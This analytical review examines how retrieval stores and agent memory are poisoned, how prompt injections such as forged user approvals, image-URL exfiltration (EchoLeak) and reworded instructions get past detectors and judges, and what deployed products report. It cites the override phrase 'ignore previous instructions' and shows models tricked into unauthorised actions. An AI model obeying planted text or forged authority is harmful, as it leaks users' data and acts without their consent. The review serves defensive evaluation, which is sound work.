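The proof assumes that the false answer needs a majority, or three of five runs. But the algorithm sorts the responses into "correct", "malicious" and "neither", and picks the most frequent verdict. If two runs are malicious, two are correct and one is neither, the result is a tie, and the paper gives no rule for breaking it. If the attacker wins ties, two runs can be enough. At least two of the five samples contain the injected entry 36.7% of the time, so without knowing how often the clean runs split this way, we have to take that as the worst case instead of 10.4%. With seven runs the attacker doesn't need a tie, because three malicious verdicts outnumber two correct and two neither. The worst case is then 24.4% instead of the stated 7.1%.

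Clean runs could easily split like this. A sample that includes the genuine expense rule produces a correct answer, and a sample without it probably produces "I don't know", which counts as neither.

The problem may be visible in Sharma's results for a small store with ten genuine entries. With one injected entry, the bound is 41.5%. A plainly stated false policy succeeded 37.8% of the time, and the "flooding" variant, which paraphrases the false policy, succeeded 43.1% of the time. Sharma attributes the excess to sampling error because the confidence interval of 38.6% to 47.7% includes the bound. That is reasonable for one result, but flooding also exceeded the bound with two injected entries (83.1% against 81.2%) and with three (96.2% against 94.5%). If the true rates were exactly at the bounds and the trials were independent, an excess this large across all three tests would occur about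 3% of the time. The excess could still be due to chance, but it could also be due to the rule for choosing the verdict.

The judge that assigns the verdicts is the other weak point. To label "$50,000" as malicious, it needs either the company's actual limit or the answer the attacker wants. No model could have learned the fictional company's policies in training, but each test scenario specified both answers. A company whose judge had the correct limit could reject every false answer without a vote. As written, the algorithm also returns a response that the judge has labelled malicious if that verdict is the most common.

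Sharma checked the judge by having a second model reassess 84 responses, and the two agreed on 97.6% of them. The labels are therefore consistent, but a judge might not be able to assign them in a real company, where nobody has written down the attacker's goal.

When Sharma counted identical responses on the same runs instead of using the judge, the attack succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios rather than 2. The false answer was nearly the same each time, while the uncertain answers from the clean runs were worded differently, so the false answer could win even if it appeared in only one or two runs.

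Both problems are fairly simple to fix. The judge could group responses by meaning, which requires only deciding whether two responses agree, and the system could give an answer only when at least three of five runs support it. The bound of 10.4% would then follow from the proof, provided that the judge groups correctly and clean runs never produce the false answer. However, the system would give no answer more often.

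### Why the count does the work

Suppose the system retrieves ten texts, of which six give the limit as $50,000 and four give $10,000. An attacker may have planted the six, in which case the true limit is $10,000, or the four, in which case it is $50,000. The ten texts are identical in both cases.

As in the paired-case theorem, a system that uses only the texts and the query gives each answer with the same probability in both cases. Its chances of being right in the two cases therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one is ½ or less. This holds whether the system votes, looks for contradictions or samples at random.

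A bound of at most four planted entries rules out the first case, because at least two of the six must then be genuine. If genuine entries agree with one another, the limit must be $50,000. Nothing in the texts supports the bound, so the operator has to supply it from outside, which makes it non-content information, like a signature. If the bound is six or more, both cases remain possible. With five entries on each side and a bound of five, the texts support both answers equally, which is why RobustRAG's certified accuracy reaches zero at five in ten. Xiang and colleagues likewise say that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't answer from the passages alone.

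The assumption that genuine entries agree is just as necessary as the limit on injected texts, because a guarantee based on that limit can also block genuine updates. If no t injected texts can change an answer with probability above δ, then t genuine notices with the same wording can't either. This does almost no harm for settled facts that many independent sources repeat, such as the name of the highest mountain.

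### Quotas and identities

Sharma suggests audit logs as one of the controls for enforcing a limit on the number of injected entries. Audit logs help to find and remove injected entries afterwards, but they don't limit how many are present when an employee asks a question.

A write quota has to limit the total number of entries. Sharma mentions caps on interactions per session or per day, but in a store that keeps every entry, these only slow the attacker down. At one entry a day, an attacker has 30 entries after a month. SMSR's bound already exceeds one half with three injected entries in a pool of 20.

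A quota also applies to each account rather than each person. If each account may contribute one entry on a subject, someone with two accounts raises SMSR's bound from 10.4% to 40.2%. One participant pretending to be many is called a Sybil attack, a name John Douceur gave it in a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

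Douceur considered two alternatives. A system can require each identity to prove that it has some resource, for instance by solving a computational puzzle. But a participant with ten times the resources of the weakest honest one can pass as ten identities. If the system doesn't test all identities at the same time, the participant can reuse its resources and pass as any number. A system can also accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for, but a large enough group of false members can vouch for as many more as it likes.

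A company can often provide the central authority. It issues accounts to its employees, so an attacker who controls two accounts, each with a total quota of one entry, can plant at most two entries. The count bound depends on how many accounts an attacker could control, and it holds only if every entry counts against the account of whoever actually supplied the text. An agent that reads web pages on an employee's behalf breaks this condition, because whoever wrote those pages can use the employee's quota to plant entries.

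On the open web, an attacker can register more sites. Xiang and colleagues justify their small limit on the number of injected texts by arguing that an attacker is unlikely to capture all the top results of a trusted search engine. This argument relies on an estimate of how hard search engines are to manipulate, and it may hold for popular questions. For an obscure question with three relevant pages, a few new sites might be enough to capture the top results.

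### A small share of the store can dominate the results

A limit on the share of injected texts in the whole store gives almost no protection, because an attacker can aim every injected text at one query, while the genuine texts are spread across many topics. The number of texts the attacker needs therefore depends on the competition for places in that query's results, and hardly on the size of the store. In a store of 21 million passages, a limit of one in a million still allows 21 injected texts, more than enough to fill ten places in the results.

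Sharma cites an attack called MemoryGraft in which 10 of the 110 entries in a store, about 9%, made up 48% of the entries retrieved. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) uses groups of six passages that support the same false answer in different words. Six passages are about 0.00003% of the collection it uses, which has 21 million Wikipedia passages. With each of two retrievers, about four of the six reached the top ten on average.

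This overstates the attack somewhat, because Lee and Kim placed the six passages directly in a shortlist of 200 or 1,000 candidates, so the passages only had to win the final ranking. Four injected passages out of ten can still win a vote without being a majority, because a voting system counts only the passages that answer the question, and some of the other six may not. If three genuine passages contain the answer and three are only about the same subject, the injected passages win by four votes to three.

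Duplicate detection works well against an attacker who posts the same text six times. A filter that looks for shared words caught every group of copies in Lee and Kim's tests, but none of the reworded groups. Comparing embeddings catches more of them, at a cost:

| Similarity threshold | Reworded groups caught | Genuine pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
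| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because one counts groups and the other counts pairs. Six genuine passages on the same topic make 15 pairs, so at the middle threshold the chance of flagging at least one pair could be well above 1.8%. A perplexity filter flagged 99% of the reworded groups, but Lee and Kim give no false-alarm rate for it.

Rewording also made the passages more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave one model ten passages, of which six were injected, two supported the correct answer and two were others. The model repeated the false answer 4.0% of the time when the six were copies and 22.8% when they were reworded. The attacker usually failed even with six of the ten passages, because the model often declined to answer or gave a third answer. A system that takes a strict majority vote would be easier to attack here, since six consistent votes always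 beat two.

Sharma's duplicate check rejects any new entry whose embedding is too similar to that of an existing genuine one. A notice that raises the expense limit to $50,000 has nearly the same embedding as the old $10,000 rule, so the check would probably reject it whether the finance department or an attacker wrote it. For its real update to win a vote, the company would have to post several differently worded copies, as an attacker would.

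## Experiments with ordinary-looking injected text

No filter can separate identical texts, but most injected texts differ from genuine ones in some way, and a filter that measured the right feature could catch them. Several groups have tested existing filters on injected text that reads like ordinary writing, and most of the filters did badly. They measured vocabulary, fluency or distance from other texts, but the harm came from a false claim or from a sender who had no authority to make a request.

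### False statements in an agent's memory

The plainest injected text in these tests comes from Karunanidhi, who added false statements to an agent's memory in August 2026. The memory was LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in about 50 sessions of past chat. Given each of 120 questions and its true answer, a language model wrote three short exchanges that gave a plausible false answer. The exchanges reused the question's wording so that the retriever would return them, but they were not tuned against the retriever or the filter. The 360 planted entries made up 1.2% of the memory.

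Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The system retrieved 15 entries per question, and on average three were planted, so nearly every planted entry must have reached the model. A planted entry ranked first for every question. The attack success rate was lower than one might expect from this drop, because the answering model, Claude Sonnet 5, had instructions to abstain if the memories didn't contain an answer. Karunanidhi attributes only part of the drop to the model repeating false claims.

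Each entry first had to pass a screen with four stages: format checks, a detector for passwords and other secrets, a list of injection patterns, and a language model classifier. The screen refused none of the 360. Yet it flagged 83.2% of 250 indirect injections from a standard test set, and only 3.5% of harmless texts containing trigger words. (Karunanidhi's abstract gives 1.5% for the harmless texts, but that figure belongs to a version without the classifier.)

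Little of the screen's success on the standard set came from recognising injections. The detector for secrets caught 155 of the 208 texts that the screen flagged, because many of those attacks were attempts to steal data and contained strings that looked like credentials. The injection patterns caught none. A statement that the user has 15 playlists contains neither a credential nor a command, so only the classifier could have flagged it, and the classifier had no access to the true number.

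The 83.2% counts flags, while the zero counts refusals, and a flag from the classifier leads to a refusal only if its confidence is at least 0.8. This difference probably doesn't matter, since Karunanidhi describes the planted entries as passing unflagged. If the 360 entries were independent, zero refusals would put the true refusal rate below about 1%. But one model wrote them all in the same style, so the figure applies only to this screen and to entries of this kind.

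A filter that compared new entries with old ones could have detected the contradiction between 15 playlists and 20. But 78 of LongMemEval's 500 questions concern facts that the user later changed, and a filter that blocked contradictions would keep the new facts out of memory. The existing screen already rejected 109 of 124,462 ordinary exchanges in a run without any attack, because they contained strings that looked like passwords.

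### Emails that claim permission

An email can also do harm when its sender has no authority to make the request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical within each pair except for one clause. In that clause, the sender either claimed that the user or a company policy had already authorised the email assistant to act, or said only that an automated reply would be fine. Both versions mentioned the assistant, and neither contained phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

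Two Meta classifiers were tested on distinguishing the versions. Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Both were trained to detect the vocabulary of an instruction override, which these emails lacked.

This result is limited because the two clauses differ, and a classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to spot claims of prior approval. But companies do approve things in advance, so that classifier would also block genuine notices.

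An assistant that knows the user's instructions has more information to use, but it may still ignore them. When the user had authorised only reading, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that claimed permission. SecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist injections, replied to 88%. Both also replied to many of the neutral emails (50% and 85%), so the false claim added only three or four percentage points. Neither model sent anything when tested on 4,300 human-written injections of a more conventional kind.

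Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then let an attacker revise its emails. In all 150 scenarios, the user had asked the assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for something like a summary. The original emails made it send an unauthorised reply in one scenario (0.67%). The attacker, another copy of the model, wrote an email, read a judge's explanation of why it had failed, and tried again, for up to 15 rounds in each of three separate attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

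The most common tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user. The assistant could recognise a claim of approval in the body of the email as the sender's own assertion, but it treated the same claim as the user's instruction when it appeared in a quoted message under the user's name. A record of the user's sent messages would have exposed the forgery, but that record isn't part of the email.

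Repeated attempts explain only part of the rise from 0.67% to 96.7%. The attacker's instructions already recommended forging a message from the user, and its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. An attacker who knows what the assistant trusts may therefore need only one attempt, which makes attacks harder to catch by watching for repeated failures. The best emails also worked on models they hadn't been written for, succeeding 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. An attacker could develop emails privately on one model and use them against another.

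In these attacks, the emails reached the assistant without passing through a separate content filter. The attacks test whether a capable model can judge authority by reading, as a model judge would also have to do.

### What injection detectors respond to

To find out what detectors measure, Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, varied the wording of an instruction separately from its position. Some instructions sounded harmful, such as those promoting a scam. Others sounded harmless but still overrode the user's task, for instance by making the model translate its answer into another language. Each instruction appeared once on its own and once inside a document. Three released detectors gave these average probabilities of an attack:

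| Instruction | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds harmless, on its own | 0.523 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| Sounds harmless, in a document | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Sounds harmful, on its own | 0.226 | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| Sounds harmful, in a document | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.012 |

A detector that recognised indirect injections should give an instruction a higher score when it appears inside a document, because instructions to the model should not come from there. In five of the six comparisons, the score fell. The larger Prompt Guard model responded mainly to harmful wording. With ProtectAI, the surrounding text hid the instruction. When Biswas surrounded harmless-sounding instructions with 600 characters of a coherent document, their average score was 0.007, compared with 0.600 for 600 characters of meaningless padding. The low score was therefore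 caused by the ordinary text rather than the extra length. This is a problem for retrieval systems, where injected text normally arrives inside a document.

Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. At those thresholds, the detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of harmless-sounding instructions in documents. They missed only 14%, 1% and 8% of jailbreak prompts, which resemble the attacks they were built to catch. Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of harmless documents made the results worse, with at least 96% of the instructions missed. Sending borderline cases to a person wouldn't have helped much either, because the missed attacks had average scores below 0.01 and didn't look borderline.

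A small language model used as a judge, Qwen2.5 7B, did better at ranking, with an AUC of 0.91 on these instructions. It still missed 80.5% of them at the threshold chosen on direct prompts, so a better threshold could have helped. But a judge that follows instructions can also follow those in the text it is judging. When Biswas added a sentence telling the judge that the content was safe, it missed 31 attacks that it had caught before and caught 10 that it had missed, out of about 210. With the same sentence added, ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard model each caught over 100 more attacks, because the sentence was full of words they associate with injections.

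The documents had a median length of only 19 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the instruction. They all came from one benchmark, and the instruction was always at the end. Results for long web pages could differ.

### Fluent text and outliers

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured how often perplexity filters miss injected passages from an attack that keeps them fluent. These passages had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages. A filter with a threshold of 50 caught 8.7% of the fluent injected passages, compared with 94.2% of those from an earlier attack that didn't control fluency.

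The figure is low partly because the attack rejects any passage that scores above 50. Still, nearly 5% of genuine passages exceed that threshold, so the filter hardly distinguished the fluent injections from ordinary text. Two learned detectors caught about a third of the injections. People with experience in language research also missed most of them, flagging 14.7% of the injected passages and 7.3% of the genuine ones.

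Outlier filters rely on false texts standing apart from genuine texts on the same subject. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, found that how far a false text stands apart depends heavily on how the filter measures distance. Their fact-checking system retrieves sentences about a claim, and a trained classifier rates how true the claim is. A language model wrote five misleading sentences for each claim in the training data, such as invented company statements denying real events. These sentences made up 3.1% of one evidence collection and 7.4% of another.

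RAGDefender, a filter that combines shared vocabulary with embedding similarity, caught 94% of injected texts in its original tests but only 27% to 38% in these. The filters here reduced 20 retrieved sentences to 10, so dropping ten at random would have removed about half of the injected ones, more than RAGDefender did. A filter based on shared vocabulary alone caught only 17% to 27%, presumably because sentences written to discredit a claim repeat its words, while genuine web reports go off topic.

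GLAD, the filter Qazi and colleagues propose, did much better. It scores each sentence on how closely its embedding matches those of the other retrieved sentences and on how isolated its vocabulary is, then drops the ten most suspicious. It caught 70% to 86% of the injected sentences. On the harder collection, with one of the two retrievers, contamination had cut the classifier's F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) from 0.271 to 0.140, and GLAD raised it to 0.236. With no attack, the filter barely changed F1, leaving it at 0.270.

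This is good evidence that a content filter can help. But Qazi and colleagues put false sentences only into the training evidence, and the evidence retrieved at test time was clean. The result therefore shows that the filter protected a classifier's training, not how well it would protect an answer given to a user. The attacker also knew nothing about GLAD, and Qazi and colleagues suggest that an informed one could defeat GLAD's check for isolation by copying the vocabulary of the genuine sentences.

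Discarding text did little harm without an attack because there was plenty of evidence. The system could discard half of what it retrieved because the remaining sentences usually supported the same conclusion. If a new expense limit appears in only one notice, discarding that notice loses the information.

### Harmless text that detectors block

A detector can catch more ordinary-looking attacks by blocking more text, but it may then block more harmless text too. Shire and Kim (2026) measured these false alarms in *PIDS-Bench*. Their most accurate detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 on a standard test and blocked 1.2% of the test's harmless prompts. They then tried it on 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics. It blocked 31% of those from public collections and 48% of those they had written themselves.

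A different threshold would not solve this. None of the three detectors trained for the study had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while blocking 10% or fewer of the public prompts. At that F1, the lowest average share blocked was 22.6%. About a third of all the harmless prompts scored above 0.9, so any threshold that caught most attacks would also block them.

Shire and Kim also retrained the detector with 419 extra harmless examples. False blocks fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The detector had learned to recognise the kind of harmless prompt that its developers write. A company that tested its filter only on its own examples could easily conclude that it had fixed the problem.

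Wording explains much of the pattern. The original detector blocked 59% of the public prompts with instruction-like phrasing, such as a request to play a role, and 25% of the other public prompts. Documents about attacks also tend to use the same vocabulary as attacks, and a rule-based detector that caught only 3.5% of attacks still blocked 23% of the harmless security prompts.

These sets are deliberately hard, and Shire and Kim don't present the rates as estimates for normal traffic. They tested prompts sent to a model, not passages retrieved from a store. But the problem extends beyond texts about security, since one of the simpler detectors flagged 25% of passages from European Court of Human Rights cases.

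Even when a detector rarely blocks harmless text, its false alarms can outnumber its true ones if attacks are rare. The DeBERTa detector's alarms are correct 89% of the time when one input in ten is an attack, but only 7% of the time when one in a thousand is. With so many false alarms, reviewers will soon learn to ignore them all.

### When attackers adapt

Karunanidhi's attacker never saw the screen, and most of the detector tests above used fixed texts. Earlier, Nasr and colleagues had studied attackers who can respond to the defence. Their attacks all followed roughly the same process of proposing an injection, observing how the defended system reacted, and using the result to write a better one. The methods were gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites promising candidates, and a competition with over 500 human participants. The researchers chose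 the method they thought most likely to work against each of the 12 defences and checked the successes by hand.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded against both defences more than 95% of the time. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One injection that worked against Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request doesn't protect against this, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

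Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test and used different attacks, so their success rates can't be used to rank the defences. The results do support the conclusion that the original near-zero rates were very weak evidence of how the defences would do against a determined attacker.

Other work on indirect injection found smaller but still large effects. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks broke all eight defences tested, each with a success rate above 50%. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the best attack on each defence for a small Qwen model succeeded on average 21.7% of the time with fixed texts and 41.8% with adaptive ones. For a small Llama model, the increase was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, a trained injection classifier, was among the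 defences that had looked strong against fixed texts.

A November 2026 follow-up from Google DeepMind suggests that the attacker's skill strongly affects whether injections succeed. Fixed attacks no longer work on frontier models, and injections from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues therefore used a swarm of AI agents that work in teams, share notes and build on one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as recording health data while booking a tutor. Every model became much easier to attack as the attacker's capabilities improved, and the strongest swarms still found working injections for the most robust models.

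Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker mostly harmless goals, which a model may have had less reason to refuse than a request to steal data. They chose these goals to separate respect for the user's instructions from knowledge of security. They also switched off the filters that normally operate outside the Gemini models, so the experiment measures only the models and not how much protection those filters would have added.

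### Defences that worked and attacks that failed

Adapting to a filter can weaken an attack. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections as innocent-looking prose and kept the version that each detector scored as least suspicious. Prompt Guard 2's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, and ProtectAI's from 65% to 87%. But the target model complied with the original injections 38.5% of the time, and with the versions selected for the two detectors only 15.4% and 19.8% of the time.

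Rewriting the injections probably left the attacker worse off overall. After rewriting, 15.4% of the injections both got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and 16.5% did so with ProtectAI. In Biswas's earlier test of about 210 unmodified injections against the same target model, the figures were 23% and 29%. A cleverer attacker would rewrite only the injections that the detector catches and check that each new version still works. Biswas did neither, and tried only four rewrites per injection.

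This protection depends on the injected text being an instruction. Making a command sound like ordinary prose can make the model less likely to follow it. But a false expense limit is already ordinary prose, and an attacker can reword it freely without making the number less clear.

Layered defences also made Qian's attack succeed less often. With one injected passage for each question, it succeeded 57.5% of the time against an undefended system. The rate fell to 41.5% when the system added keyword search and a reranker, a model that reads each passage together with the query and reorders the results. It fell to 21.3% when the system also answered from each of ten passages separately and took a vote, although answers took 11 times as long.

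An attacker who knew about the reranker regained little. The success rate rose from 46.8% to 51.2% against the reranker alone, and from 41.5% to 44.1% when the system also used keyword search. The attacker had to satisfy several ranking methods at once while keeping the text fluent. However, Qian tested adaptation against only one small reranker and never against the vote. The vote also relies on the limit of one injected passage per question, so it doesn't test content filtering. The success rate against the vote should arguably have been lower still, since one injected passage can't outvote two genuine ones that agree. Presumably the genuine passages often gave no answer or gave different ones.

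The most impressive result comes from a filter on the model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended configurations, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The filter, written in ordinary program code, checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

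That check was easier than filtering retrieved text. The developers knew which secrets they had planted, so the code could presumably compare each response with a fixed list. A filter on retrieved text can't do the same, because nobody has a list of every false policy an attacker might plant.

Some attacks failed even without a filter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also had their attacker use persuasion, such as stressing the harm of not replying, instead of forging approval. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It worked 79% of the time on GPT-5.2, but in some of those cases the attacker broke the rules by claiming approval. Kurakin and colleagues found that Siren, the only adaptive attacker whose code they could reuse, had a very low success rate even on older models.

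### What a test can settle

One injected text that gets through disproves the claim that a filter blocks all of them. Repeated trials can also disprove a certificate if attacks within its stated limits succeed clearly more often than δ allows. The experiments disprove such claims for many filters in use. They also give useful estimates of how much a filter slows down an attacker who doesn't know about it.

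These experiments can't show that every possible filter would fail, because they cover only two: the one Karunanidhi tested on 360 entries and the home-made one Sharma tested on 15 scenarios. Karunanidhi's broader conclusion, that screening by content can't generally detect false statements, rests on the argument that the text doesn't contain the facts needed to check it. Karunanidhi's result of zero illustrates that argument but adds little support, since a poor screen could have produced the same number.

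Failed attacks are even harder to interpret. The 15,000 attempts on the output filter would imply a leak rate below about 0.02% if they were independent samples from a fixed population of attacks. But an attacker who revises each attempt doesn't draw such samples, and a new idea may succeed on the first try. The swarm compromised models that Siren and the human competitors rarely could.

Most of these tests also compare injected text with genuine text that differs from it in some way. Karunanidhi's screen flagged almost none of the ordinary memory entries, but none of those entries was a genuine correction worded like the planted ones. Likewise, the email classifiers were never tested on separating real approvals from forged ones. The decisive test for the expense limit would run a filter on the finance department's real announcements and on planted ones in the same style, then count how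 many of each the filter blocked.

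## What deployed systems and their makers report

Security researchers have also found injections that work against products in everyday use, and the makers of those products have published their views on what filters can do. Nearly all of this evidence concerns instructions, such as a command in an email to send out private data, rather than false statements. This may be because stolen data attracts more attention than one wrong answer from an assistant that makes mistakes anyway.

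### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, the company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability that let an outsider steal data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public information. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

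Microsoft used a classifier to screen content for cross-prompt injection attempts (XPIA), its term for instructions that reach an assistant through material such as emails. Reddy and Gujral write that the classifier would have flagged an email telling Copilot to ignore its previous instructions. The attack email avoided such phrases and read like a request to its human recipient, for instance to compile some project files. It also told the reader not to mention the email, giving compliance as the reason.

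This explanation fits the laboratory results for classifiers that look for the vocabulary of an override, but it is partly an inference, because Microsoft's classifier is proprietary and Reddy and Gujral didn't reproduce the attack. A better classifier might have caught the EchoLeak email, since genuine emails hardly ever ask for confidential data to go into a web address.

Two further safeguards, which restricted the links and images in Copilot's answers, also had gaps. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, a month before public disclosure. According to Reddy and Gujral, the reported changes include removing certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Both depend on provenance, specifically whether a message came from outside the organisation. Aim's researchers took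 a similar view, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, that an "underprivileged" email should not be able to relate to privileged data.

Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot's design would block EchoLeak if Copilot never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. But Copilot would then also ignore a genuine delivery date from a new supplier.

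*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak therefore shows that an attacker could get past a deployed classifier, but not how often attackers do. To estimate that, we would need to know how many injections arrived and how many the classifier blocked, and incident reports don't record blocked attempts.

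The absence of known victims is also weak evidence. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, in which hidden text in an email made the agent send inbox data to an attacker's site. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the user's employer might have seen no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

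### Businesses that plant recommendations

There is better evidence about who tries to plant text in practice. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to influence the assistants' memories. The links sat behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled instruction to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source. The companies worked in finance, health, legal services and other industries, and one was a security vendor. Free software lets any website add such a button.

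Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group. Defences that assume a limit on the number of injected texts therefore need a limit that covers everyone with something to sell, and a quota on each company would not cap the total. But rival companies promote different products, so their texts wouldn't all support the same false answer.

The prompts arrive as if the user had typed them, so a filter on retrieved text doesn't check them until the assistant retrieves the stored memory. By then the entry may record only that the user considers a certain site a trusted source. A user who does trust that site could have asked the assistant to store the same sentence, so the filter can't distinguish the two entries by their text. Recording that the text came from the user's side of the conversation wouldn't help, because the click makes both entries look like the user's own request.

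Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' memories, but not how many succeeded. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. All 50 prompts contained easy-to-find phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and the search queries that Microsoft recommends to security teams look for those same words. If its researchers searched in a similar way, they would have missed any company that worded its prompt more subtly.

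### What makers and authorities claim for filters

Microsoft (2025) divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It puts its own injection classifier, Prompt Shields, in the probabilistic group and calls deterministic detection an open research challenge. It therefore doesn't rely on blocking every injection, and it advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed.

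In its definition, Microsoft attributes the uncertainty to randomness in the system, such as the way a model samples words. That is a little misleading for a classifier, which can give the same wrong verdict every time.

The deterministic defences Microsoft describes mostly limit what happens after an injection gets through. They include access controls on files, rules that block known ways of sending data out, and a requirement that users approve emails before they are sent. These defences guarantee only what their rules cover. Copilot already had rules about links and images when Aim found EchoLeak, but the attack used routes those rules did not cover.

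OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns an agent that operates a web browser for the user. It concludes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". To find weaknesses, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker could try each injection in a simulator, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the text before finalizing it. One of its emails made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

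This attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers and outside reports had missed, and OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them. The attacker may have missed other strategies, although an outside attacker would have to look for them without access to the agent's reasoning.

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a later post from OpenAI, is more specific about filters. Its example is an email about a company restructuring which states that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and submit them to an outside address. Researchers had reported the attack to OpenAI in 2025, and it worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI writes that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such developed attacks, because detecting them becomes as hard as detecting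 a lie, often without the necessary context. This is close to the argument from identical text, but OpenAI presents it as a lesson from experience and doesn't say how many attacks the filters miss.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but language models don't separate them, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advises caution about filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword those phrases, and about any product that claims to "stop" injection.

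He recommends safeguards in ordinary program code that limit what the system can do. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Applying the rule requires knowing whose text it is, so it depends on provenance.

None of these statements is a proof or comes with the data to check it. Microsoft and OpenAI have a commercial reason to claim more for their filters, which makes their admissions somewhat more credible, but low expectations also make later failures easier to excuse.

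Limiting actions gives little protection against false answers. For example, OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user. If a planted notice makes the assistant tell an employee that she can spend $50,000 without approval, the safeguard would not trigger because no information leaves the conversation.

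### Injection rates in the 2026 system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and risks. The cards now report much lower rates of successful injection than they did a year ago, but none of these rates certifies robustness. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) describes prompt injection as impossible to prevent in general but increasingly possible to block in specific cases.

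The closest thing to a common test comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security. Its benchmark hides instructions in untrusted content and tries to make an agent steal data, destroy it or move money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks, while Schneier on Security and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* quote results from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5. These are the chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded:

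| Model | Anthropic's card, July 2026 | OpenAI's card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% |

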